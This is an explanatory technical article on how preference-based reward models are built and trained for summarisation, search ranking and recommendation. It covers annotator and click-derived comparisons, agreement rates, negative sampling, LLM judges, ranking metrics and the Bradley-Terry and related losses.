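# Preference-based reward models for summarisation, ranking and recommendation with language models

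## Summarisation, ranking and recommendation as tasks for a language model

A preference-based reward model is a neural network that takes an input and a candidate output and returns a number that estimates how good people would find that output. Developers train it on records of which of two outputs a person preferred for the same input. They then use it to tune a language model, after the model's initial training, to write outputs that score higher. The method became widely known through the chatbot ChatGPT, but one of its first large tests was on summarising forum posts. Researchers have since applied it, and simpler methods derived from it, to ranking search results and recommending films, books and products.

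### What goes in and what comes out

A summariser takes a long text and returns a short one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used posts from Reddit, where writers often add their own summary, labelled TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). After filtering, the dataset held 123,169 posts, each with a writer's summary of 24 to 48 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips before a first date, a cycle ride to the beach. In his own summary, he wrote that he was "going to the beach, terrified". A model tuned on human comparisons wrote that he was "cycling to the beach" and "a bit nervous and excited". Both summaries are acceptable, and no fixed rule determines which is better, so the researchers paid people to choose, based on how faithfully each summary conveyed the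 post to somebody who read only the summary.

In search, the input is a query with a set of candidate documents, and the output is an ordering of those documents. A fast system first retrieves the candidates from a large collection, and a slower model, the reranker, then reorders that short list. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) divides rerankers into three types. Pointwise rerankers score each document alone and sort by score, pairwise rerankers compare two documents at a time, and listwise rerankers process several together and return a new order. In listwise reranking, a language model can generate the order as text. For example, a prompt printed in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025) numbers the passages and instructs the model to list them all in descending order of relevance and write nothing else, so the whole output is a string such as 9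 > 4 > 20.

A recommender takes a user's history, the items they bought, watched or read in chronological order, and predicts the next item. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt that contains the history and a list of candidates, and the model answers with the title of one candidate. *LBR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model writes a title token by token. A prefix tree, a branching index of every title in the catalogue, blocks any token that could not lead to a real item. The system follows several promising branches at once and produces a scored list of titles.

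The tasks differ in what a researcher can check an answer against. For ranking, a search engine company can pay people to grade documents for relevance. A recommender's log shows what users did next, but not which unseen items they would have liked. A summary can at best be compared with another summary.

### A language model as a policy

Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. For example, a two-token title whose tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 has probability 0.2. The model thus defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs for an input. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, a distribution over actions is called a policy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), explaining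 the correspondence to statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the prompt as the state and the response as the action. A policy assigns a probability even to outputs it would almost never write, so one can compare the probabilities of any two summaries under the model, including two written by people.

After its initial training on a large body of text, a language model only continues text. Lambert (2025) shows this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments about gambling law and the calendar. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce correct outputs for a set of inputs. This makes a recommender much more likely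 to give valid answers. In tests by Chen, Tan and colleagues, Llama 2 without tuning gave a valid answer in 34 to 44 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, while TALLRec, a language model fine-tuned on user histories, did so in 93 to 98 per cent.

SFT gives the model no information about worse outputs, because its loss, the quantity that training reduces, depends only on the probability of the tokens in the given answer. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, showed the effect of this in a small experiment. They fine-tuned a model of 350 million parameters on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a collection of dialogue comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, and tracked the probability of the rejected responses, which were never used as targets. The probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses rose together, and some rejected responses became more probable than the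 preferred ones. This happens because two replies to the same question resemble each other far more than either resembles an average web page, so training on one also makes the other more probable.

A result from one small model is weak evidence, but the argument depends on the form of the loss, not the size of the model. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, fine-tuned several pretrained models on preferred outputs and likewise found no significant improvement in how the models ranked preferred against rejected ones. SFT data for recommenders also leaves out the rejected options, because it pairs each user's history only with the item the user chose. In summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues identify two more problems with imitation. It treats an invented fact and a harmless choice between synonyms as the same kind of error,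 and it trains the model to copy the poor examples in the data along with the good.

### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's preferences in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples so that it can do the task. They then have the model write several outputs for the same input, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict those choices. In the last step, the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. A KL penalty discourages the language model from moving away from a fixed copy of the fine-tuned model (the reference model), which keeps its outputs close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are informative.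 Developers can then repeat the last two steps, starting with comparisons of the new outputs.

Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that a system learning from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, whereas a judge need not be able to do the task well. SFT also adjusts the model token by token, while RLHF, as Lambert puts it, works at the level of the whole response and shows the model what to avoid.

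RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it between SFT and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that uses a program to check answers, which is possible for much of mathematics and coding. Liu and colleagues regard RLHF and this newer method as complementary, because no program can check tone or helpfulness. Other methods, most notably direct preference optimisation (DPO), tune the language model on the comparisons without training a separate reward model. The term "preference tuning" covers all the methods that use comparisons.

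### Origins in learning to rank

The reward model is older than its use on language models. Stiennon and colleagues credit their reward modelling approach to learning to rank, the field that trains search engines to order documents. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, trained a neural network called RankNet on ordered pairs of documents, using 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine with up to 1,000 returned documents for each. The network gives every document a score, and a probabilistic cost function penalises it when the scores of a pair disagree with the known order. Replace the query with a Reddit post and the documents with candidate summaries, and the result is close to the reward model of 2020. (The formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability goes by the names of Bradley and Terry and comes with the training of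 reward models.)

The idea of inferring preferences from behaviour also came from search. Older methods needed experts to judge relevance, which is slow and expensive. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) proposed training on the search engine's click log instead. Recommenders rely on the same kind of evidence today.

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the reinforcement learning half of RLHF to a separate origin, preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Combining the two halves changed how the scores are used. RankNet's scores only order existing documents, whereas RLHF trains another model to write texts that the reward model scores highly, and these can be unlike any that the annotators compared.

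### Measures

ROUGE, the traditional automatic measure for summaries, counts how many words, or short runs of words, a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. It can therefore penalise an accurate summary for using different words. The reference for the beach post has "going to the beach", so a summary with "cycling to the beach" loses credit, although the post does mention cycling, and "nervous" gets no credit against "terrified". Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE scores matched their labellers' choice between two summaries about 57 per cent of the time when both came from models trained by imitation, and about 50 per cent, no better than chance, when both came from the model tuned on human feedback.

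The usual alternative is the win rate, which is how often judges prefer one model's output to another's or to a human reference. Equal quality gives 50 per cent, and the figure means little unless the report says what the model was compared with. Human judges are the standard, but they cost money and their verdicts depend on who is judging. Language models are cheaper, but Chen, Malladi and colleagues caution that they have biases of their own.

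Ranked lists need other measures, such as hit rate@k, the share of test cases in which the right item appears among the top k. With k = 1, the setting that Chen, Tan and colleagues use, it measures only whether the first suggestion was right, so a correct item in second place counts the same as one in last place.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG@k, takes position into account. Each of the top k results contributes its relevance grade, divided by a discount that grows down the list:

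$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

NDCG@k is this sum divided by the largest sum that any order of the documents could reach, so it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a search returns five results, with relevant ones (grade 1) at positions 2 and 5 and irrelevant ones (grade 0) at the other three. The system then moves the result at position 2 to position 1.

| Position | Credit for a relevant result | Before | After |
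|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | – | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.631 | 0.631 | – |
| 3 | 0.500 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.431 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Sum | | 1.018 | 1.387 |
| Best possible sum | | 1.631 | 1.631 |
| NDCG@5 | | 0.62 | 0.85 |

Moving the higher relevant result up one step to the top of the list adds 0.23 to the score, while moving the lower one from position 5 to position 4 would add only 0.03. In recommendation tests with a single right item, that item scores 1 in first place, 0.5 in third place and 0 anywhere below position k, whereas hit rate@k gives full marks for any place in the top k.

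### Three meanings of ranking quality

Papers on preference tuning use "ranking" for three different things, and a gain in one need not bring a gain in the others.

Ranking quality ordinarily means how well a system orders the results it shows a user. NDCG and hit rate estimate this from stored data, and live tests estimate it from users' behaviour.

The measure of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred output the higher score. Users do not see these scores, which serve to guide training or to pick one output from several.

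Chen, Malladi and colleagues define a tuned language model's ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred output at least as high a probability as the other. They use it to examine what the training methods do, but they do not recommend it as a measure of a model's quality. Ranking accuracy can stay low even when training has moved the probabilities in the right direction. For example, if tuning raises the preferred output's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 and lowers the other's from 0.04 to 0.03, the preferred output is still less probable.

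Reward scores and probabilities rank real summaries differently. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on pairs of summaries from their tuned models, the reward model agreed with labellers 62 per cent of the time. Labellers preferred the summary with the higher probability at most half the time. Those probabilities came from the models trained by imitation, so the comparison does not test the tuned policy.

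How much a policy's probabilities matter to users depends on the task. Somebody who asks for a summary sees only one text. A listwise reranker writes out an order, and users see that order whatever probability the model gave to the alternatives. In a recommender that scores titles by their probability, the probabilities determine the ranking. Each additional token can only lower a title's score, so long titles rank lower regardless of the user's taste, as Li and colleagues show. The usual correction, dividing the score by the number of tokens, favours long titles instead, because their later tokens are often nearly certain once the prefix tree has ruled out the alternatives. Li and colleagues weighted each token by how many continuations the tree allowed, and also corrected for the extra attention that long titles draw in the user's history. NDCG@5 rose by an average of 16.82 per cent across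 three Amazon datasets.

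## Collecting comparisons from annotators and from user behaviour

Developers can get comparisons for a reward model by paying annotators to choose between outputs, inferring choices from users' behaviour, or having another language model choose. The reward model learns from whatever influences those choices, including habits that have little to do with quality.

### Choosing among four outputs, or two

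Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. For each input, a hired labeller saw four outputs and picked the best. Showing four outputs lets the labeller judge more candidates for each long post they read. Each choice yields three pairs, matching the winner with each of the other outputs, but doesn't show how those three rank against each other. A full ranking of four would yield six pairs, though *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, notes that ranking becomes mentally demanding as the list grows.

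The team had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which can hold more information per label than comparisons. But two good labellers often used the scale differently, so the team had to convert their scores before combining them. Scores also drifted during training as labellers adjusted to the changing model's outputs. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy, such as always giving one of those numbers. Experiments on synthetic tasks indicated that comparisons were almost as useful as ratings, although they don't record how strong a preference is.

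Stiennon and colleagues showed labellers two summaries at a time and captured some of the strength of their preference with a nine-point scale, which ran from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. The team trained the reward model only on which summary labellers preferred, and used the confidence values to help select held-out comparisons for testing it. Labellers also wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would probably miss.

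### How often people agree

Both teams measured how often two people made the same choice. The table gives the rates in per cent.

| Who made the choices | 2019, sentiment (best of four) | 2019, Reddit summaries (best of four) | 2020, Reddit summaries (better of two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choosers | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Two researchers | 62 | 61 | 73 |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44 | 38 | 77 |
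| Two labellers | 38 | 46 | 72 |

The 2019 paper is inconsistent about labeller agreement. Its main text gives 38 per cent (sentiment) and 46 per cent (summaries) as the agreement between authors and hired labellers, but its appendix gives those figures as the agreement between pairs of labellers, as in the table. Either way, the authors agreed with the labellers much less than with each other.

The two years' percentages are not directly comparable, because two people choosing at random agree a quarter of the time on four options and half the time on two. A rough correction subtracts the chance rate and divides by the most that anyone could gain over it:

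$$\frac{\text{agreement}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

With this correction, agreement between researchers on summaries barely changed, from 0.48 in 2019 to 0.46 in 2020, while agreement between researchers and labellers rose from 0.17 to 0.54. The correction is crude, since the summaries came from different models and the 2020 figures leave out cases where the researcher or labeller had no preference. Still, such a large rise suggests that the labelling improved, and the team had changed a good deal about how it was done.

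In 2019, the labelling company Scale AI trained its workers with brief instructions and about a hundred examples from the researchers. The reward model was learning from new labels while the language model was still in training, so the labels had to arrive quickly. The checks often identified a poor worker only after some of that worker's choices had gone into the reward model. In 2020, the researchers sent labellers large batches of comparisons and retrained between batches. They gave labellers paid training with immediate explanations of the researchers' own choices, and kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They answered questions in a shared chat room, sometimes discussed disagreements by video call, and dismissed the weakest performers.

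The earlier arrangement produced a tuned model that mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent on news articles. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to the human-written ones in 96 per cent of cases. Their instructions told them to penalise invented information but did not mention copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. High agreement among labellers would not expose a problem like this, because people who use the same shortcut agree with each other, which is a good reason to compare their judgements with those of somebody who does the task slowly.

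Even careful judges disagree when comparing similar outputs. In a 2020 study, researchers agreed about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest pairs, which were two varied samples from the same tuned model, and about 80 per cent of the time on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95 per cent when they discussed the comparisons. Some of the original disagreement therefore probably came from oversight rather than differences in taste, although people also defer to one another in discussion.

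A majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, but the team usually bought one label per comparison and spent the money on more comparisons. Attempts to clean the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels improved it less than confident ones but were still worth including, and excluding workers with poorer agreement did not help. All these figures measure agreement with the researchers, whose judgement defined a good summary for the project, so they are not evidence of what Reddit's readers would have preferred.

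### Whether high agreement makes better training data

If doubtful labels are worth keeping, developers may not want a dataset on which all annotators agree. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on the 2020 comparisons, using pairs that more than one person had judged. Agreement ranged from an even split of 22 votes, on a pair of summaries about a road trip, to all 22 votes for the same summary, on a pair about dating a married man.

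Researchers built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels like that of the full data, and one drawn at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The mixed set gave the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set was clearly the worst. This is unsurprising, since the label on an evenly split pair is nearly random.

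The reward models also differed in which qualities they rewarded. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The mixed set did best on relevance, the selection of important content, with 0.74 against 0.51 for the high-agreement set. The high-agreement set did better on factual consistency, with 0.75 against 0.35. A developer mainly worried about invented facts might reasonably choose the high-agreement data.

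Finally, Gooding and Mansoor tuned a small summariser against each reward model. The mixed set led to the highest ROUGE scores before overfitting began, and the low-agreement set led to the lowest. With the high-agreement set, two of the three ROUGE variants did not improve. They attribute this to people agreeing most when one summary is obviously worse, which means a model trained on such pairs can choose correctly using superficial cues.

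The evidence for the last step is weak. ROUGE is a poor guide to which summary people prefer, and the study did not include human judgements of the tuned summaries. Few pairs had repeated labels, so the random set also ended up close to the mixed one. There is strong evidence against training mainly on contested pairs, but the evidence for preferring a mixture to high-agreement pairs is limited to reward-model accuracy and some aspects of quality. Strengthening it would require human judgements of the final summaries.

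### Turning clicks into pairs

A search engine collects far more choices than any team of labellers, but its users never say what they are choosing between. Joachims gave the example of somebody who searches for "support vector machine", sees ten results and clicks on numbers 1, 3 and 7. If the user reads from the top, they passed over result 2 before clicking on 3, and passed over 2, 4, 5 and 6 before clicking on 7. The rule is to prefer a clicked result to every skipped result above it, which here gives five pairs:

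- 3 over 2
- 7 over 2, 4, 5 and 6

The click on result 1 produces no pair, because no result ranked above it. The rule also does not rank the three clicked results against each other, and it leaves out results 8 to 10, which the user may never have looked at.

Treating each click as a vote for the page would be simpler but misleading, because users seem to click on the most promising of the results they see, even when all of them are poor. Joachims cites data from a university search engine that used three ranking methods. People judged the methods to differ substantially in quality, yet the average position of the clicked links was about 6 for all three.

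To test the rule, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eyes of students who used Google to answer ten questions. Separate judges ranked the same results by how promising they looked. The preferences inferred by the rule matched the judges' 80.8 per cent of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5 per cent of the time. In a second round, judges read the pages themselves instead of the short descriptions on the results page, and agreement was 78.2 per cent between the rule and the judges and 86.4 per cent between two judges.

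The experiment also measured position bias, the tendency of higher results to attract clicks regardless of their relevance. This is partly because people look less often at results further down. But the students looked at the first two results almost equally often and still clicked far more on the first. The researchers secretly swapped Google's top two results for some of the students. When the judges considered the second result on the swapped page more relevant, users clicked on only the first in 10 cases and on only the second in 7. The researchers attribute this preference for the first result to trust in the search engine. The numbers are small and the participants were all students, but the bias appeared with and without the swap.

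The rule resists position bias because every pair it produces favours a lower result over a higher one, so a user who blindly clicks on the first result contributes nothing. If the rule had instead preferred a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it, blind clicks on the first result would have produced pairs that matched the judges 62.4 per cent of the time, simply because Google's order was already fairly good. The drawback of the safer rule is that its pairs can never support keeping the current order.

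### When an untouched item counts as disliked

No rule can recover a user's preference about an item they never saw, a problem called *exposure bias*. When a system shows only some items, users may not have clicked the others because they weren't interested or because they never had the chance. The problem is worse in recommendation, where the data often record what users chose but not what else was on the screen, so there are no skipped items to pair with the chosen ones.

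Recommender systems usually draw negatives at random from the items a user never interacted with, and treat them as less preferred than the items the user did interact with. *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* (2026) calls this the most basic approach. Its weakness is that some of the sampled items are false negatives, which the user would have liked.

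Suppose a service has 1,000 films. Mira has watched 10 of them, including *Blade Runner*, and would enjoy 20 of the remaining 990, including *Arrival*, which the service has never shown her. The training procedure samples *Arrival* as a negative example, which counts as Mira preferring *Blade Runner* to it. The model lowers its score for *Arrival*, and probably for similar films too. If the service then shows her fewer such films, she has fewer chances to watch them and correct the error.

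A random draw picks one of those 20 films only 2 per cent of the time, so the method works tolerably well. But if training uses 20 negatives for each film she watched, about a third of those sets will contain at least one false negative. Random negatives also tend to be too easy to teach a model much, such as a gardening programme that a science fiction fan has not watched. Developers therefore look for harder negatives, such as untouched films that the model already scores highly, but these are also the films Mira is most likely to enjoy. If 10 of the 20 highest-scoring untouched films would suit her, a negative drawn from that group has a 50 per cent chance of being false.

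One remedy is to pick negatives that the user probably saw. *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling* draws them from items that are popular among similar users but that this user has not touched. *Correct and Weight* (2026) instead gives doubtful negatives less weight in training. Records of what the system displayed would help more, but *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) argues that items a user saw and ignored may still interest them. *Evidence Before Sampling* (2026) proposes a way of finding negatives but warns against reading its output as a customer's actual dislikes. Some platforms ask users directly, through questionnaires or reaction buttons.

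The same assumption affects tests. If a recommender suggests *Arrival* and the film isn't in Mira's stored history, the usual measures count it as a mistake. Otero and Parapar (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, point out that this favours systems that recommend popular items, because those make up most of the recorded choices. A model that learned from false negatives can therefore score well on a test that contains the same errors.

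### Language models as judges

Otero and Parapar propose using a language model to fill in the missing judgements. The model turns a user's past ratings into a written profile of their tastes and uses it to grade films or books that have no recorded response. To limit the work, it grades only items near the top of the lists from several recommenders. These grades are meant for testing, whereas *S-GRec* (2026) trains a recommender partly on preference signals from a language model adapted to the task.

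Most of the evidence on how well such judges match people comes from search, where studies report Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for chance in the way described above, except that the chance rate depends on how often each judge uses each label. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On a Brazilian Portuguese search collection, *NormasTCU* (2026) found a kappa of 0.55 to 0.73 between human annotators and 0.63 to 0.91 between language-model annotators, but mostly 0.41 to 0.60 between a model and a person. As with the labellers of 2019, high agreement within a group did not guarantee agreement with others. The models tended to overrate relevance, and those that did so most matched people least. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) found that agreement with people also depended heavily on how the prompt described the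 search topic.

For preference tuning, the more relevant test is whether a model can choose between two texts. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of three to eight billion parameters on pairs of passages that human assessors had graded differently. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order. Reversing the order changed the model's choice in 24 to 45 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and the dataset. When a model chose the same passage both times, it agreed with the human grades in 85 to 93 per cent of cases.

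One remedy is to ask the judge about each pair twice and discard the pairs that get contradictory answers. Asking once and applying a confidence threshold would take fewer queries but would not work, because in about three quarters of the contradictory cases the model was more than 95 per cent confident both times. Discarding pairs, however, would leave mostly easy ones, much like Gooding and Mansoor's high-agreement set, because contradictions were more common when the two passages were close in quality. These were small models, and stronger ones may contradict themselves less, but the check is simple enough to run on any judge.

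Language models' judgements appear more reliable when researchers use them to compare whole search engines. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites a large study by Upadhyay and colleagues in which labels from a language model ranked competing systems much as the reference labels did, though less so on individual topics. Errors on single documents can cancel out when averaged over many searches. This happens less when the labels are used for training, because the reward model learns recurring errors, such as overrating a certain kind of passage. Yu and colleagues also warn of circularity when language models both produce a ranking and judge it, since an apparent improvement may only reflect the models' shared preferences.

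Recommendations are harder for anyone other than the user to judge, because the right answer depends on the individual user. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared an LLM judge with 47 users, who gave 277 verdicts on recommended episodes. The judge identified 66 per cent of the episodes that clashed strongly with a user's interests. However, for 17 per cent of all episodes, the judge approved the recommendation and the user did not. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) counters this over-approval by instructing its judge to reject an item by default.

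Training the judge on human verdicts can also help. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) found that this brought a judge model closer to human annotators on three tasks: identifying users' interests, predicting the tags of items they might want, and explaining recommendations. None of these tasks involves choosing directly between two items on a user's behalf, which is the judgement a comparison records.

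## Training a reward model on comparisons

A reward model begins as a language model, usually one already fine-tuned for the task. Developers change its last layer so that it returns a single number, then train it to give higher scores to the outputs annotators chose than to the ones they rejected.

### From predicting tokens to giving a score

A language model computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token in a text, which reflects that token and the tokens before it. The output layer converts the latest hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next. In the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used, each hidden state has 1,280 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. To make a reward model, developers replace the output layer with a linear head, which multiplies each of the 1,280 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The head's weights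 start at random values, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the network.

The input is the post followed by one summary. As Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, the head usually takes the hidden state of the last token, which in a left-to-right model is the only one that reflects the whole summary. The network processes the two summaries in a comparison separately, so after training it can also score a summary on its own.

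Suppose the first summary scores 1.2 and the second 0.4. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the difference into a probability that an annotator will choose the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the post, y₁ and y₂ are the summaries, r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A difference of 0.8 gives 0.69. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. With y₊ for the chosen summary and y₋ for the other, it is:

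$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big)$$

| Annotator's choice | Probability the model gave it | Loss | Push on the score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 0.69 | 0.37 | up, 0.31 |
| Second summary | 0.31 | 1.17 | down, 0.69 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which sets the size of the correction. It equals the probability that the model gave to the option the annotator rejected, so surprising choices change the model most. If 69 of 100 annotators choose the first summary, the 69 corrections of 0.31 that raise the difference in score cancel the 31 corrections of 0.69 that lower it, and the difference stays at 0.8. The difference is therefore an estimate of how people would split. When everyone agrees, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference minimises it. Developers commonly train on the comparisons only once, which limits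 this kind of overfitting.

Liu and colleagues point out that this is logistic regression. If the hidden states stay fixed, the difference between two scores is the head's weights applied to the difference between the two hidden states. In practice, training also changes the hidden states, so the network learns which features of a summary to represent as well as how much weight to give each one.

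### Why the scores need a zero point

Adding 10 to both scores in the example leaves the difference at 0.8 and the loss at 0.37, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. Annotators only compare outputs for the same input, so a different constant could be added to the scores for each post without changing the loss. A summary that scores 2 on one post is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another.

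Developers therefore choose a zero point themselves. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, which means a summary with a positive score is better than the average reference by the model's estimate. Ziegler and colleagues, who retrained their reward model 19 times while tuning the policy, also rescaled it so that outputs from the original language model had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise each retraining could have changed the size of the rewards and therefore their weight relative to the KL penalty. However, rescaled scores no longer translate directly into Bradley-Terry probabilities. Halving the example scores to 0.6 and 0.2 keeps their order but lowers the predicted preference from 0.69 to 0.60.

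### Choices among several outputs

For best-of-four choices, Ziegler and colleagues used a loss based on the softmax function, which extends the same idea to more than two options. The probability of choosing output b is:

$$P(b \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4}e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

With scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.5, the first output has a probability of 0.52. For two outputs, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

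If annotators rank the whole list, the Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a series of such choices. The annotator picks the best output, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For K outputs numbered from best to worst:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K \mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

For the same four scores, the probability of the order from highest to lowest is 0.52 × 0.48 × 0.62 × 1, or about 0.155. The first factor, 0.52, is the probability from the four-way choice. If the scores were equal, every order would have a probability of about 0.042. Lambert gives the open chat models Starling 7B and 34B as examples of systems that used this kind of loss.

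For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs, up to 36 per prompt. Pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, and shuffling them into the dataset as if they were independent made the reward model overfit. OpenAI instead kept all the pairs from a prompt in one training batch and averaged their losses, so that prompts with more outputs did not carry more weight.

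Softmax and Plackett-Luce both assume that the odds between any two outputs do not depend on the other candidates. Suppose summaries A and B are equally good, and the candidates also include a near copy of A. Both models give each of the three summaries a one-third probability of being chosen, although readers would presumably still choose B half the time.

None of these losses uses the strength of a preference. Meta included it in Llama 2's loss by subtracting a margin from the score difference. If annotators rated one response 5 and the other 2, the margin might be 3. A score difference of 0.8 would then give a loss of 2.31 instead of 0.37, so training would push the scores much further apart. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because its benefit had shrunk as the amount of data grew.

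### Accuracy and length bias on summaries

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 raises accuracy by a little over 3 points. Quadrupling the size of the model raises it slightly more without new labels, but each score takes more computation.

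The team trained these models only on Reddit posts, but also tested them on summaries of news articles. On the news summaries, the model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with labellers 66.5 per cent of the time, and one with 1.3 billion did so 62.4 per cent of the time. Labellers agreed with each other 66.9 per cent of the time, so the larger model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller could. These similar rates do not show that the model judged summaries in the same way as a labeller, because the two could each disagree with a second labeller on different summaries.

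Tests on edited summaries showed that the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model favoured length more than people did. When labellers made small changes to improve a summary, the model scored the improved version higher 82.8 per cent of the time, close to the 84.1 per cent for a separate group of people. When an edit swapped the roles of the people in the story, the model scored the original higher in 97.2 per cent of cases. But when an improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 76.4 per cent of the time. Tuning a policy to raise such a score can therefore produce summaries that are longer than readers want.

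### When no set of scores fits the choices

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every output has a fixed score and that people choose between outputs according to the difference in their scores. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out when this assumption holds and what training produces when it does not.

The condition holds, for example, when the chosen and rejected outputs for an input come from two independent sources. The fitted score is then the logarithm of how much more common an output is among the chosen outputs than among the rejected ones. An output that appears four times as often among the chosen outputs scores log 4, or about 1.39. Many recommenders meet this condition by design, since they draw their negatives independently at random. Their scores therefore depend on how they draw the negatives.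 Popular films score highly if every film is equally likely to be a negative, but they lose much of that advantage if they are drawn more often as negatives, even though users' preferences are the same. The condition can fail when developers create the preferred output by editing the rejected one, because the two are then not independent.

When the Bradley-Terry model does not hold, training finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones. It measures the gap by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the pairs in the data. Pairs that annotators compared more often therefore count for more, which can change the scores a great deal.

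Suppose 70 per cent of readers prefer summary A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C, and 70 per cent prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, and the scores that training produces depend on how often annotators compare each pair, even if readers' preferences stay the same. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, training gives all three summaries the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. If they compare A with B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It predicts that 67 per cent of readers will prefer A to B, which is nearly right, but it predicts the wrong winner for the other two pairs.

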